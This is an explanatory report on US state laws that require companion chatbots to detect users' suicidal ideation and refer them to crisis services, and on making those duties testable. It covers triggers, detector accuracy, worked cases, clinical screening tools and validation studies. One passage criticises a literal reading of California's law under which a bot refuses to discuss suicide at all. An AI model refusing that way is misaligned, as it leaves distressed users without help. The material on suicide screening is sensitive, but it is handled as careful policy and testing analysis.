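# Turning legal requirements for chatbots into behavior that can be verified

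## What do the laws require a chatbot to do?

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current ones run on large language models. Some people talk with a chatbot for company, every day for months, and one that sustains this kind of human-like relationship with its user is called a companion chatbot. Since November 2025, a growing number of laws, most of them in American states, have required companies that offer companion chatbots to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or speaks of self-harm, and to direct that user to a crisis service. The same laws contain simpler duties, such as reminding the user every few hours that they are not talking to a human.

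A statute does not change a chatbot by itself. Lawyers and engineers first have to turn the wording into a specification, a description of behavior exact enough that two people who look at the same reply will agree on whether it complies. Engineers then build a system to match, and testers check whether it does. A regulator or an outside auditor may then check the testers' work. If the safeguard fails and a user comes to harm, a court has to decide who is liable. A requirement can lose some of its content at each step. How much it can lose depends largely on the statute's verbs, which may require a company to have something, try to do something, or make something happen.

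Several deaths helped prompt these laws. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a bot on the companion platform Character.AI, and his mother sued the company that October. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT, a general assistant. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that a Colorado girl named Juliana began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. What part the chatbots played is for the courts to decide. The difference between a companion app and a general assistant matters because some of the laws clearly cover both and others may not.

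### Behind the chat window

A chatbot consists of several pieces of software, though it appears on the screen as one speaker. The central piece is the language model, which takes in text and produces a continuation. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software around it must send the conversation so far with each new message. The system prompt comes before the conversation and contains standing instructions that the company writes and the user normally never sees. It may set up a persona, forbid certain topics or specify what the chatbot should do when someone mentions suicide.

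Many companies add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels text. It can score the user's message before the main model receives it, or the reply before the user sees it, and a score above some threshold triggers an action. The last component is the interface, the app or web page that displays the reply. It can also display things the model didn't generate, such as a button that calls a crisis line or a notice that appears after three hours.

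A crisis referral, meaning a message that directs the user to a crisis service, can therefore reach the user in two ways. The model may write it into its reply because of its training or its system prompt, or the classifier may trigger a card in the interface with fixed wording. The statutes don't specify which. The two may look alike to the user, but a tester has to treat them differently, because the card goes wrong only when the trigger fails or the software breaks, while a referral that the model writes can vary from one run to the next.

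The model developer trains the language model and may license it to others, the operator offers the chatbot to the public, and the user talks to it. OpenAI is both developer and operator of ChatGPT, but a start-up with a companion app may well license its model from a large developer. The start-up then controls the system prompt, the classifier and the interface, but cannot retrain the model.

Nearly all the duties fall on the operator. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, defines the operator as whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) also includes whoever controls such a platform. Colorado's rules may also cover a developer that sells a finished chatbot to other businesses, because the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making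 Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) counts a service as publicly available even when the operator offers it to a third party through sale or licensing.

### Degrees of ideation, and the errors a detector makes

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. Clinicians often grade its severity with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a structured interview that the Colorado Department of Law cites in its August draft as one acceptable method. The scale starts with a passive wish to be dead or not to wake up. It then moves to active but general thoughts of killing oneself, then thoughts that include some idea of how, then thoughts with some intention of acting on them. The highest level is a worked-out plan and the intention to carry it out.

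New York's law, as AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces it, defines self-harm as intentional self-injury "with or without the intent to cause death", so a person can meet the definition without wishing to die. Colorado and Washington use the same definition.

Users do not state their level of risk. Someone with a passing dark thought may describe it dramatically, and someone with a plan may write calmly about putting their affairs in order. An indirect disclosure is a message, or a series of messages, that signals risk without stating it. Much harmless language also sounds alarming, such as complaints about a murderous commute or the plot of a crime novel.

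A risk detector can flag a case of real risk (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative). It can also leave a harmless conversation unflagged (a true negative) or flag it by mistake (a false positive). Three ratios summarize its performance. Sensitivity is the share of real risk cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of cases without risk that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged cases that involve real risk.

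Sensitivity, specificity and precision can be very different for the same detector. In an invented example, 200 of 100,000 conversations involve real risk. The detector flags 180 of the 200, so its sensitivity is 90%. It also flags 998 of the other 99,800, so its specificity is 99%. But only 180 of the 1,178 flagged conversations involve real risk, so its precision is about 15%, and roughly six referrals in seven go to people who were not at risk.

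The cause is that risk is rare, so one percent of a very large group outnumbers ninety percent of a very small one. If *p* is the share of conversations with real risk, then

precision = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

To bring precision up to one half in this example, with sensitivity unchanged, specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.8%.

An operator can trade these errors against each other by moving the threshold. Suppose it flags only the 60 conversations with the most explicit messages, and all 60 involve a real risk. Precision is then 100%, but the operator has missed 140 people at risk. Colorado's August draft would have operators report a "referral accuracy" that amounts to precision. On its own, that figure would give operators a reason to flag fewer conversations, but the draft would also require them to describe how they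 find the cases they failed to detect. The New York, California and Oregon statutes and the Colorado bill set no minimum for any of the three ratios.

### Twelve states

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. As of early December 2026, the other nine are not yet in force. The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Oregon's and Washington's start on 1 January, according to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026). Colorado's starts the same day.

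The laws differ considerably in which chatbots they cover. To meet New York's definition, a system must do three things: retain information from earlier sessions to personalize the conversation, ask emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Oregon's definition has the same structure. A general assistant that remembers its users but never asks unprompted how they are feeling could arguably fall outside both.

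The California and Washington laws cover systems that can give human-like replies and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Gluck points out that this may include tutors and assistants whose main purpose is something else. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are the broadest, covering bots that simulate human conversation and interaction, whether or not they offer companionship. McQue reported that technology firms were trying to get the rules written to exempt some of their key products.

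Even an exemption can depend on a bot's behavior. The California Legislature exempted video-game bots only if they cannot discuss mental health or self-harm. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) exempts a bot for a narrow topic if, among other conditions, it cannot maintain dialogue related to suicidal ideation or self-harm. An operator that relies on such an exemption has to know that its bot cannot have these conversations, and if the bot uses a language model, that takes testing too.

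### The duties in the statutes

New York's duty is the oldest of these. Section 1701 of the General Business Law, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion that lacks a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses to it. In these laws, a protocol means an operator's policies, procedures and technical measures for such cases. New York's protocol must include detection and a notification that refers the user to a crisis service such as 988, the national suicide and crisis line.

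That notification is due "upon detection". If the system misses a user's expression, no referral is due, and the legal question becomes whether the efforts at detection were reasonable. The answer depends on the quality of the detector, for which the statute gives no measure.

California's law instead starts with what the chatbot might produce. An operator may not let its companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for "preventing the production of suicidal ...". As one means of doing this, the protocol must include a notification that refers the user to crisis services "if the user expresses" suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. That provision does not use the word "detect", which appears later, in the section on annual reports. Gluck reads the act as requiring detection anyway, as do Tobey and colleagues. This seems right, since an operator must recognize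 what a user has expressed before it can respond with a referral.

New York's referral requirement depends on what the system detects, while California's depends on what the user expresses. On a strict reading, California's law therefore requires a referral even when the system misses what the user expressed. The wording also supports the answer an operator would presumably give, which is that its duty is to maintain a protocol, that its protocol provides for referrals, and that one miss is an error in carrying it out.

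Taken literally, "suicide content" in the California text includes a kind and sensible reply to someone who has just confessed to suicidal thoughts, and even the referral itself. The reporting section adds to the problem by mentioning protocols to prohibit a chatbot response "about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Colorado's bill has nearly the same phrase, but the Colorado Department of Law's August draft tries to fix it by treating the phrase as covering responses that describe, instruct in, encourage or otherwise facilitate suicide or self-harm. Oregon's legislature avoided the problem by writing "encourages" into the statute. The difference matters for training because a bot that refuses to talk about suicide at all complies with California's literal wording but leaves users without help when they most need it.

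According to Gluck, Washington's HB 2225 bars an operator from deploying a companion chatbot unless the operator "maintains and implements" a protocol for detecting and addressing users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol must include reasonable methods for identifying such expressions, a requirement that also covers eating disorders. It must also provide automated or human responses that refer users to crisis resources, and include reasonable measures to prevent content that encourages self-harm or describes how to commit it. Gluck expects the eating-disorder clause to cause trouble because operators will have to distinguish harmful talk about food from ordinary talk about health.

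A protocol could stop after one referral and still meet the express minimum in New York, California or Washington. Oregon's law requires a further step. Its protocol must use evidence-based methods to detect input that "consists of suicidal ideation or intent or self-harm ideation or intent". The companion must respond with a referral to 988, including contact details and a hyperlink. If the operator has identified the user as under 25, the referral may be to a youth line instead. If the user continues after the referral, the protocol must provide "additional intervention", which the operator must design using clinical best practices and expertise. The statute does not define that phrase, and Gluck notes that it is unclear whether an operator is expected to take a more active role than handing out resources.

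Colorado's act has a similar second stage. The House's amended text of 20 April 2026, which predates the signed act, requires the operator to implement a protocol for responding to "a user prompt regarding suicidal ideation or self-harm". It must refer the user to a crisis service other than a law enforcement agency and have "escalation procedures for repeated or severe crisis indicators". The August draft rules cite that last phrase from the enacted law and define it. Indicators are repeated if they recur throughout a user's interactions with the service, and severe if they reflect a heightened level of risk on an evidence-based measure.

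Under that definition, the system has to carry information from one conversation to the next so that it can detect recurrence, which a classifier that scores single messages does not do. It also has to grade the severity of risk rather than just flag risk as present or absent. A mild signal can call for escalation if it recurs often enough, so a user who never expresses more than a passive wish to be dead may still qualify.

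The laws also differ in how broadly they define the input that triggers their requirements. Input that "consists of" suicidal ideation sounds narrow, while a prompt "regarding" suicidal ideation sounds broad enough to include a student's request for help with an essay on the subject. New York, California and Washington fall in between, covering what a user "expresses". If a man asks for help with a farewell letter to his family, many clinicians would want to find out whether he is suicidal, but a lawyer could argue either way about whether he has expressed suicidal ideation. Indirect disclosures in general are ambiguous in this way.

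Three of these states also use the phrase "evidence-based methods", whose meaning is a large question in itself. California's SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and Colorado's bill has the same requirement with self-harm added. Tobey and colleagues are therefore wrong to name Hawaii's law as the only one besides Oregon's with even an indirect reference to clinical practice. Oregon's law applies the phrase to detection itself, while Colorado's bill applies it to preparing the annual report. SB 243 puts it in the reporting section without confining it to reports, so it is arguable whether a detector used in California has to be evidence-based or only the count that the operator sends to the state.

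All twelve laws require a detection and referral protocol, but Connecticut's also restricts which companion bots can be offered to minors. According to Tobey and colleagues, it forbids offering a minor a companion bot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. This ban depends on what the bot is capable of, whereas most of the other states' rules for minors require reasonable measures against bad outputs. Connecticut's list of harms is also longer than the other states' and includes offering mental health services, outside tightly defined exceptions. That item could conflict with the protocol, since a good reply to a distressed 15-year-old may look much like the start of a counselling session.

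| Law | Takes effect | What sets off the response | What the response must include | What the operator must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, article 47 | November 2025 | Ideation or self-harm that the system detects in what the user expresses | Crisis referral | No separate duty |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | The user expresses ideation, suicide or self-harm | Crisis referral | Suicide and self-harm content, by means of the protocol |
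| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Input consisting of ideation or intent | Referral to 988 or a youth line, then further intervention if the user continues | Content that encourages suicide or self-harm |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Expressions of ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders | Crisis referral, automated or through a human | Content that encourages self-harm or describes how to commit it |
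| Colorado HB 26-1263 | 1 January 2027 | A prompt regarding ideation or self-harm | Crisis referral, then escalation for repeated or severe indicators | No separate duty, but the operator reports its preventive protocols |
| Connecticut | 2027 | Expressions of ideation or self-harm | Crisis referral | Offering minors a bot foreseeably capable of listed harms |

Outside the United States, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025 that went further than any of these. The draft would have required a human staff member to take over the conversation when a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm, and the provider to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. It also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use. A final text may differ on any of these points. The United Kingdom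 started with a general law on online content, the Online Safety Act 2023. As Parliament passed it, the act dealt mainly with search services and content that users share with one another, so it was a poor fit for a companion chatbot that talks privately with a single user.

### Timers and judgments

These statutes impose several kinds of duties, which differ in the evidence needed to show that an operator has met them.

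The easiest requirement to verify is that the operator has a protocol. An inspector can ask for the document, and California, Oregon and Washington require the operator to publish its details. Most of the laws forbid offering a chatbot without a protocol, which gives the requirement some force. But an operator can have an excellent protocol and still run a poor system. Washington's law addresses much of this problem by requiring that the operator "maintains and implements" the protocol. California's law says only "maintains", which leaves more room for a good protocol that isn't put into practice.

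A duty of reasonable effort, as in New York, applies to the system itself, but an operator can miss a user and still meet it. Judging compliance means looking at what the operator did and what it could have done. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft suggests how a regulator might do this for a related duty, to take "reasonable measures" against simulated emotional dependence in minors. The department would consider whether the operator ran periodic tests with realistic scenarios, whether safeguards remained effective after model updates, whether the operator monitored the service and acted on user reports, and whether it promptly fixed the weaknesses it found.

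In October, *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reported that parents who campaigned for the Colorado law had objected to "reasonable measures" and "technically feasible measures" as weak, and that parents in the group Blue Rising wanted the legislature to strengthen the law next year. They have a point, because the operator decides what is reasonable until a regulator or a court does. But a "reasonable" standard can become stricter without a new statute, because a rate of missed cases that was once excusable stops being so as detectors improve.

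The laws also require chatbots to produce certain outputs, such as Oregon's referral with a 988 hyperlink. If the referral was due in a conversation, anyone can see whether it appeared. It is harder to decide which conversations required it.

Compliance is even harder to verify when the law bans certain outputs entirely. Testing can show that a chatbot has produced a banned output but can't prove that it never will, because users can write endlessly many things and the same model can answer the same message differently on different days. Oregon requires a protocol that "prevents" encouraging content, which is close to an absolute standard. Washington requires only "reasonable measures to prevent" it. Connecticut's ban depends on what the chatbot is capable of. If that meant any possible output, perhaps no current language model could comply, so the law presumably includes foreseeability to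 make the rule workable.

The three-hourly notice is a much easier duty to meet than detection. New York's operators must tell users at the start of an interaction (but no more than once a day), and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. A few lines of code can store the time of the last notice, compare it with the clock, and display a fixed sentence once three hours have passed, without processing the conversation. A tester can set the clock forward and check that the notice appears.

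Even the timer raises some questions. Gluck observes that California's act leaves unclear how long a pause must be to reset the count. The Colorado draft would treat exchanges as continuous despite temporary pauses, and even across separate threads or chatbot profiles. The operator also needs to know something about a user's age before it can set the timer. California's three-hourly reminder goes only to users the operator knows to be minors, Oregon's also goes to those it has reason to believe are minors, and Washington's interval for minors is one hour. Someone can settle these questions once, in writing, before an engineer starts work.

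One part of the disclosure duty can't be met with a timer. Colorado's bill also requires the disclosure when a user asks whether the service is human, and Washington requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks. Users can ask this in many ways, sometimes as a joke, so recognizing the question requires an understanding of language, though it's still clear what counts as a correct answer.

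When testing risk detection, even the correct answer can be uncertain. A user who writes that they can't do this anymore may mean a job, a marriage, or being alive, and the earlier messages may not settle which. Two experienced clinicians can read the same exchange and disagree. So before a tester can count a false negative, somebody has to establish from text alone that the risk was real, usually without being able to ask the person. The detector's own verdict depends on whether a score passes a threshold that the operator chose. The Colorado Department of Law recognizes the difficulty. Its August draft suggests that an operator's annual report might describe how it treats ambiguous and implicit indicators, how it follows risk that builds up over repeated interactions, and how it tells genuine risk from figurative or hypothetical language, but the draft does not specify how to do any of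 these.

### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado's attorney general is trying to define such terms by regulation. The chatbot act does not require the office to make rules, but according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office decided that rules would help clarify the obligations. These include the content of the annual report, for which the act lets the attorney general choose any additional metrics. The office took informal comments until 13 July 2026 and filed the first formal draft on 11 August, together with rules under a separate act on automated decisions.

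An interim draft followed on 6 October, and the department held its hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups from technology, banking and other industries objected at the hearing to the short time for implementation and to possible conflicts with existing laws. EPIC, a privacy organization, also testified, and it joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules.

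The interim draft keeps 1 January 2027 as its effective date. In a cover letter, the department said the attorney general would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" and use discretion while companies came into compliance. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replied that such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. The Chamber wanted the duties under the rules to begin at least twelve months after publication of the final text. Failing that, it wanted a grace period or staged dates. The department had not issued final rules by the time of the hearing, and Crenshaw expected them only shortly before the effective date.

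## How can the legal wording become a specification that can be tested?

New York requires "detection of user expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm," which is a good first example because it is short. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that the act defines self-harm but not what counts as an expression of it.

The phrase can be read narrowly, to cover only users who say outright that they want to die or are thinking about ending their life, or broadly, to cover anything a user writes that would make an attentive reader suspect such thoughts. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, read the New York and California laws narrowly and object that both leave out distress that emerges indirectly and gradually. The drafting gives the narrow reading some support, because a related 2025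 bill on the New York State Senate's website would have required a protocol for "possible suicidal ideation", and the enacted section does not include the word "possible".

The duty to make efforts at detecting supports the broad reading, since a plain statement takes very little effort to detect. The missing word is also weak evidence for the narrow reading, because software that reads text can never establish more than a possibility. A court could adopt either reading, and engineers need an answer before a court rules. A cautious operator would take the broad reading and record where the narrow one requires less. If it has users in Colorado, it will need something close to the broad reading anyway, since that state's law covers any prompt "regarding" suicidal ideation.

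### Six decisions

The specification first needs to define the trigger. A workable definition might be that the user's messages suggest that the user currently has thoughts of ending their own life, including a passive wish to be dead, or is deliberately injuring themselves or thinking about it. Because a transcript can't establish the user's actual state of mind, the test for "suggest" can be a judgment that clinicians are able to make from the text. A conversation meets the trigger if at least two of three clinicians, reading it independently, would want to ask the user about suicide or self-harm.

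The specification also has to define which borderline cases count as self-harm. In *Pre-Rulemaking for the Automated Decision-Making Technology (Senate Bill 26-189)* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy non-profit, asked Colorado for guidance on eating disorders, substance misuse and distress without imminent danger. "Intentional self-injury" could be read to include or exclude eating disorders and substance misuse. Giving these borderline cases their own category and reply keeps the main trigger clearly defined.

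The specification also has to define which messages the system considers. A classifier that reads one message at a time takes little compute, but "I've decided, and I feel calm about it" means something different after a week of despair than after a question about a job offer. New York's act covers what a user expresses "to the AI companion", whether in one message or several. Deciding how to treat past sessions is harder. The act applies only to systems that retain information from earlier sessions, so an operator would struggle to argue that last week's messages were unavailable. But FPF points out that detection means analyzing highly sensitive statements, while privacy law generally favors collecting less and limiting secondary uses. One compromise is to read the current conversation in full and keep from earlier sessions only a dated record of each detection and its severity. That record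 would also help operators meet Colorado's escalation duty for repeated indicators.

The legal minimum for the reply is a referral that names a crisis service. A tester can check that the service operates where the user lives, that the contact details work, and that the user can see them without opening another page. An operator will also want the bot to acknowledge what the person wrote, stay in the conversation, and supply nothing that could help someone hurt themselves. These requirements belong in a separate list, so that a tester can report breaches of the law separately from clumsy replies. The reply can also vary with the level of concern. The three community mental health support workers who advised Peart and colleagues set a standard for each of nine scenarios, ranging from pointing the user towards support while finishing the task to pausing the task.

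Public.Law's text of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires the referral "upon detection". Read literally, this would let an operator scan its transcripts once a night and show the referral the next morning. A testable clause ties the deadline to the conversation by requiring the referral to appear with the first reply after the message that meets the trigger. When signs build up slowly, no single message clearly meets the trigger. A specification can then set the latest turn by which the assistant should intervene, as experts did in an evaluation described by Peart and colleagues.

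New York's text leaves it unclear whether a second expression calls for a second referral, because "upon detection" could mean every time. An operator might decide to repeat the referral once in each new session, and again whenever the severity rises or the user asks for help. Between referrals, the bot should keep to what the user has raised and not return to the earlier small talk. Oregon's law requires a further intervention if the user carries on, so the specification there would have to describe it.

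The last decision concerns exceptions, such as fiction or questions from professionals. Each exception needs a condition that ends it. Otherwise a user in danger can trigger one by accident, or use one to get past the safeguard.

### Eight cases

The readings can be tried on eight invented cases.

| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explicit statement.** The user writes that they are thinking of ending their life. | Referral | Referral | Referral in the next reply, ahead of anything else |
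| **Passive wish.** The user would like to fall asleep and not wake up. | Arguable | Referral | Referral, with a direct question about suicidal thoughts |
| **Figure of speech.** The user's commute is killing them. | None | None | None, unless earlier messages give the words another meaning |
| **Fiction.** The user wants a scene in which a character considers suicide. | None | Depends on how closely the character resembles the user | None for the scene alone; a question if the character's situation matches the user's own |
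| **Worry about a friend.** The user's friend has talked about suicide. | None | Arguable | Crisis contacts and advice for someone who is helping a friend, counted separately |
| **Past ideation.** The user was suicidal ten years ago and reports being well. | None | Arguable | No automatic referral; a question about how things are now |
| **Clinician's question.** A nurse asks how to raise suicide with a patient. | None | None | An answer to the question |
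| **Several weak signs.** Over an evening the user mentions bad sleep, missed classes, being a burden, and finding a new home for the dog. | None | Referral | A direct question and a referral, by an agreed turn |

The dispute over a passive wish is about the word "ideation". Clinicians count such a wish as suicidal ideation, and the C-SSRS includes it. A lawyer defending an operator could argue that the user expressed no thought of suicide, only of being dead or asleep, and that the legislature could have written "passive" if it had meant to include such wishes. That argument seems weak to anyone who knows the clinical term, but the act does not define "ideation".

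"User expressions of suicidal ideation" plainly covers users who express their own suicidal thoughts. Read literally, it might also cover a user who reports a friend's, because the phrase does not specify whose ideation it is. The more natural reading is that the law concerns the user's own risk. Sending the crisis number in response to a message about a friend still has little downside, but counting that message as a detection would inflate any figure the operator later publishes, so the rule records such messages separately.

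The act doesn't specify whether it covers past suicidal ideation or only current ideation. When a person mentions past ideation, asking how they are now is better than giving a referral every time, and the chatbot can still give one if the answer is worrying. Always giving a referral is more cautious, but a person who mentions recovery would get a crisis number and might learn not to mention it.

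The readings differ most on the weak signs. No sentence in that conversation expresses a wish to die, so on the narrow reading an operator could ignore all of it, yet many clinicians would want to ask about suicide. An expert working group convened by the American Association of Suicidology, whose list Peart and colleagues summarize, separated acute warning signs, which call for immediate help, from broader signs such as hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep or mood, which call for contact with a mental health professional. The list can't be coded directly, because the acute signs include talking or writing about death, and a classifier that applied this literally would flag people writing crime novels. A crisis line may not offer the kind of help that the broader signs call for, so a good reply might mention a doctor or counsellor along with the referral that New York requires.

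The clinician's question is easy to classify under New York's law but harder under Colorado's, because it is surely a prompt "regarding" suicidal ideation. Even in New York, a chatbot can't verify that the user is a nurse. The exception should therefore cover questions about patients and end as soon as the user mentions their own state of mind.

### Why not a list of words?

Engineers could avoid most of this with a list of phrases that always trigger the referral. Such a rule gives the same result every time, the operator knows in advance what the law requires, and an inspector can check it in an afternoon.

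NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, asked Colorado for "objective, conduct-based indicators" for the ban on simulated emotional dependence in minors, though not for the suicide trigger. It argued that the ban regulates the content of speech, which invites the strictest review in court, and that the rule should instead cover definite acts, such as a bot discouraging a minor's real relationships or claiming to be the only one who understands. The request is reasonable, because an operator that can't tell what is prohibited will either break the rule or suppress harmless speech to avoid breaking it. But those indicators describe what the bot writes, which the operator controls and a tester can read, while a suicide trigger depends on what the user means.

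A fixed list of words does that badly, because it flags the commute example and misses the dog example. Requiring certain neighboring words can reduce the first kind of error, but the dog example contains no phrase that anyone would put on a list. FPF told the department that ambiguous or indirect expressions are harder to detect reliably than explicit statements of intent, and a keyword rule would miss any that don't contain a listed phrase. In its letter, NetChoice asks the state to keep detection techniques confidential because publication shows users how to get around them. That is also an argument against a statutory list, since anyone could read the words in a regulation.

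In June, the Colorado Department of Law asked in its *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology (Senate Bill 26-189)* (2026) what should inform standards for these protocols and which metrics would be misleading. The August draft leaves the choice of method open. In it, the department suggests that an operator describe how it treats implicit, ambiguous and figurative language, and which methods it uses to identify risk, such as "pattern or keyword matching", automated classification or human review. The operator could also define the risk levels it distinguishes and explain any circumstances in which it detects risk without providing a crisis resource or involving a human.

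An operator that has worked through the eight cases already has most of these answers on file. An operator that relies on keywords would have to write down that it has no method for implicit indicators, which may discourage keyword rules more than a ban would. But the items are only examples, so an operator might leave out the awkward ones and argue that its description was detailed enough.

FPF and NetChoice nearly agree on a better way to make the rules objective. FPF wants rules that require reasonable, documented processes for identifying risk and for testing and updating the system, without implying that an operator can know for certain who is suicidal. NetChoice, writing about the duties towards minors, would judge an operator's measures against documented state-of-the-art practice. But an operator can document a process that works badly. A set of test cases with agreed answers adds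 a check on results, since anyone can run the cases and count how many the system gets right.

### Four instruments made for asking people

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft defines the evidence-based methods that Colorado's annual reports require as methods "validated through empirical research, scientifically tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity, and specificity". A method is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it or another rater applies it, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The draft gives four examples of acceptable methods, all of which clinicians developed for use with a person who answers questions.

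In the short screening form of the C-SSRS, an interviewer asks everyone about a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide and past suicidal behavior, but asks about method, intention and plan only if the person confirms thoughts of suicide. The PHQ-9 is a depression questionnaire that patients usually fill in themselves. In the ninth item, they rate how often thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves have bothered them over the last two weeks, choosing one of four answers from "not at all" to "nearly every day". The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, or ASQ, began as a tool for young patients in emergency departments. A nurse asks four yes-or-no questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. If the patient answers yes to any of them, the nurse asks a fifth question about whether the patient is having suicidal thoughts right now.

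SAFE-T, by contrast, takes a clinician through five steps: identify risk factors, identify protective factors, ask about thoughts, plans and intent, judge the level of risk and choose a response, and document it all. The result is a professional judgment with no score or cut-off, so it is unclear what its sensitivity and specificity would be. SAFE-T is the draft's fourth example, but it may not meet the draft's own definition.

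None of this validation automatically applies to software that reads unprompted chat. The instruments rely on asking everyone the same questions, so a "no" is informative, but a chat user who never mentions suicide has not denied having suicidal thoughts. The questions also cover a fixed period, such as the last two weeks, and chat does not. Researchers tested these tools largely on patients, many of them already in distress, whereas chatbot users mostly want help with tasks such as writing an email. Sensitivity and specificity can both shift when the mix of mild and severe cases changes.

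Clinical practice doesn't rely on what patients volunteer either. The Joint Commission, which accredits American healthcare organizations, requires mental health services to screen everyone aged 12 or older for suicidal ideation with a validated tool, as Peart and colleagues note. They also cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. This figure concerns deaths over the following months, not the thoughts a person had on the day, so it doesn't measure how often screening tools miss suicidal ideation. But it suggests that even professionals who can ask questions should be cautious about judging risk from an encounter.

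An operator could train a classifier to label messages with C-SSRS levels and report that it uses the C-SSRS. The classifier would share the scale's labels but would still be a new, unvalidated instrument. Colorado's rule on suicide names four instruments, which may encourage this. FPF describes a similar list, the Federal Trade Commission's approved ways of verifying a parent's consent. That list was not exhaustive, but most operators kept to it for fear of liability, and it went out of date. FPF was arguing about age checks, but Colorado's list could have the same effect.

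The chatbot could also ask the questions itself once the conversation raises concern. This is much closer to the validated use, particularly for a questionnaire that people already complete alone, but it still leaves out everyone whose messages raised no concern. People may also answer a machine differently. Peart and colleagues cite a screening experiment in which participants who believed that a virtual interviewer was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing personal information. If that holds for suicide, a chatbot might get franker answers than a nurse, and cut-offs based on answers given to nurses would need to be checked.

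### What a validation study would need

A study validating the software for its actual use would first define what the software is meant to detect, such as any suicidal ideation in the two weeks before the conversation, and freeze the model and the threshold. It would then recruit ordinary users of the service, with their consent, including people whose conversations the system did not flag. Within a day or two of the conversation, a trained interviewer who doesn't know the software's result would administer the C-SSRS. Comparing the two results would give sensitivity and specificity, and running the same conversations through the system again would measure one kind of reliability. The researchers would have to report results separately for minors, for each language, and for explicit and indirect disclosures, because a good average can hide poor performance in one group.

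Size is the main obstacle. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence, takes about

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

people who really have suicidal thoughts. If two users in a thousand do, a simple random sample would mean some 69,000 interviews. Researchers would instead over-sample users with some sign of distress and correct for it afterwards, which makes the study feasible but leaves the estimate least certain for people who show no sign at all. The ethics are demanding too. The study needs clinicians on call for everyone it finds at risk, parental consent for most minors, and strict limits on who reads the transcripts.

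Most developers will use a cheaper method and have clinicians label transcripts. This tests whether the software agrees with clinicians about a text, which is useful if the clinicians agree with one another.

### When the experts disagree

Experts sometimes hardly agree when they rate chatbot replies. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari et al., 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies to mental health messages, all single answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Llama 3.2. Each psychiatrist scored every reply on eight factors, with a shared rubric and a calibration stage. Agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when differences in the scores come from the replies and near 0 when they come from the raters or from chance. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors, below the common minimum of 0.40.

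The psychiatrists' disagreement was systematic rather than careless. Their ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and the disagreement was concentrated on suicide and self-harm. Peart and colleagues attribute it to clinical approaches that variously prioritize safety, engagement or cultural context. Suppose a man writes that he sometimes thinks of ending his life and is sick of hotlines. A reply that opens with a hotline number could score well with a psychiatrist who puts safety first and badly with one who fears that he will close the app. Averaging their scores produces a middling score that reflects neither view, and adding more psychiatrists would make that average more precise without resolving the disagreement.

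An older study, *Building Trust in Mental Health Chatbots* (2024), found something similar. Three mental health experts scored GPT-3.5's answers to 100 questions. Each expert's average score out of ten was 7.2, 5.0 and 1.6 for whether the chatbot responded consistently in critical situations, and 8.0, 7.5 and 7.9 for whether it helped users manage their own health. The model is long obsolete, but its age doesn't explain the disagreement, because the experts all read the same answers.

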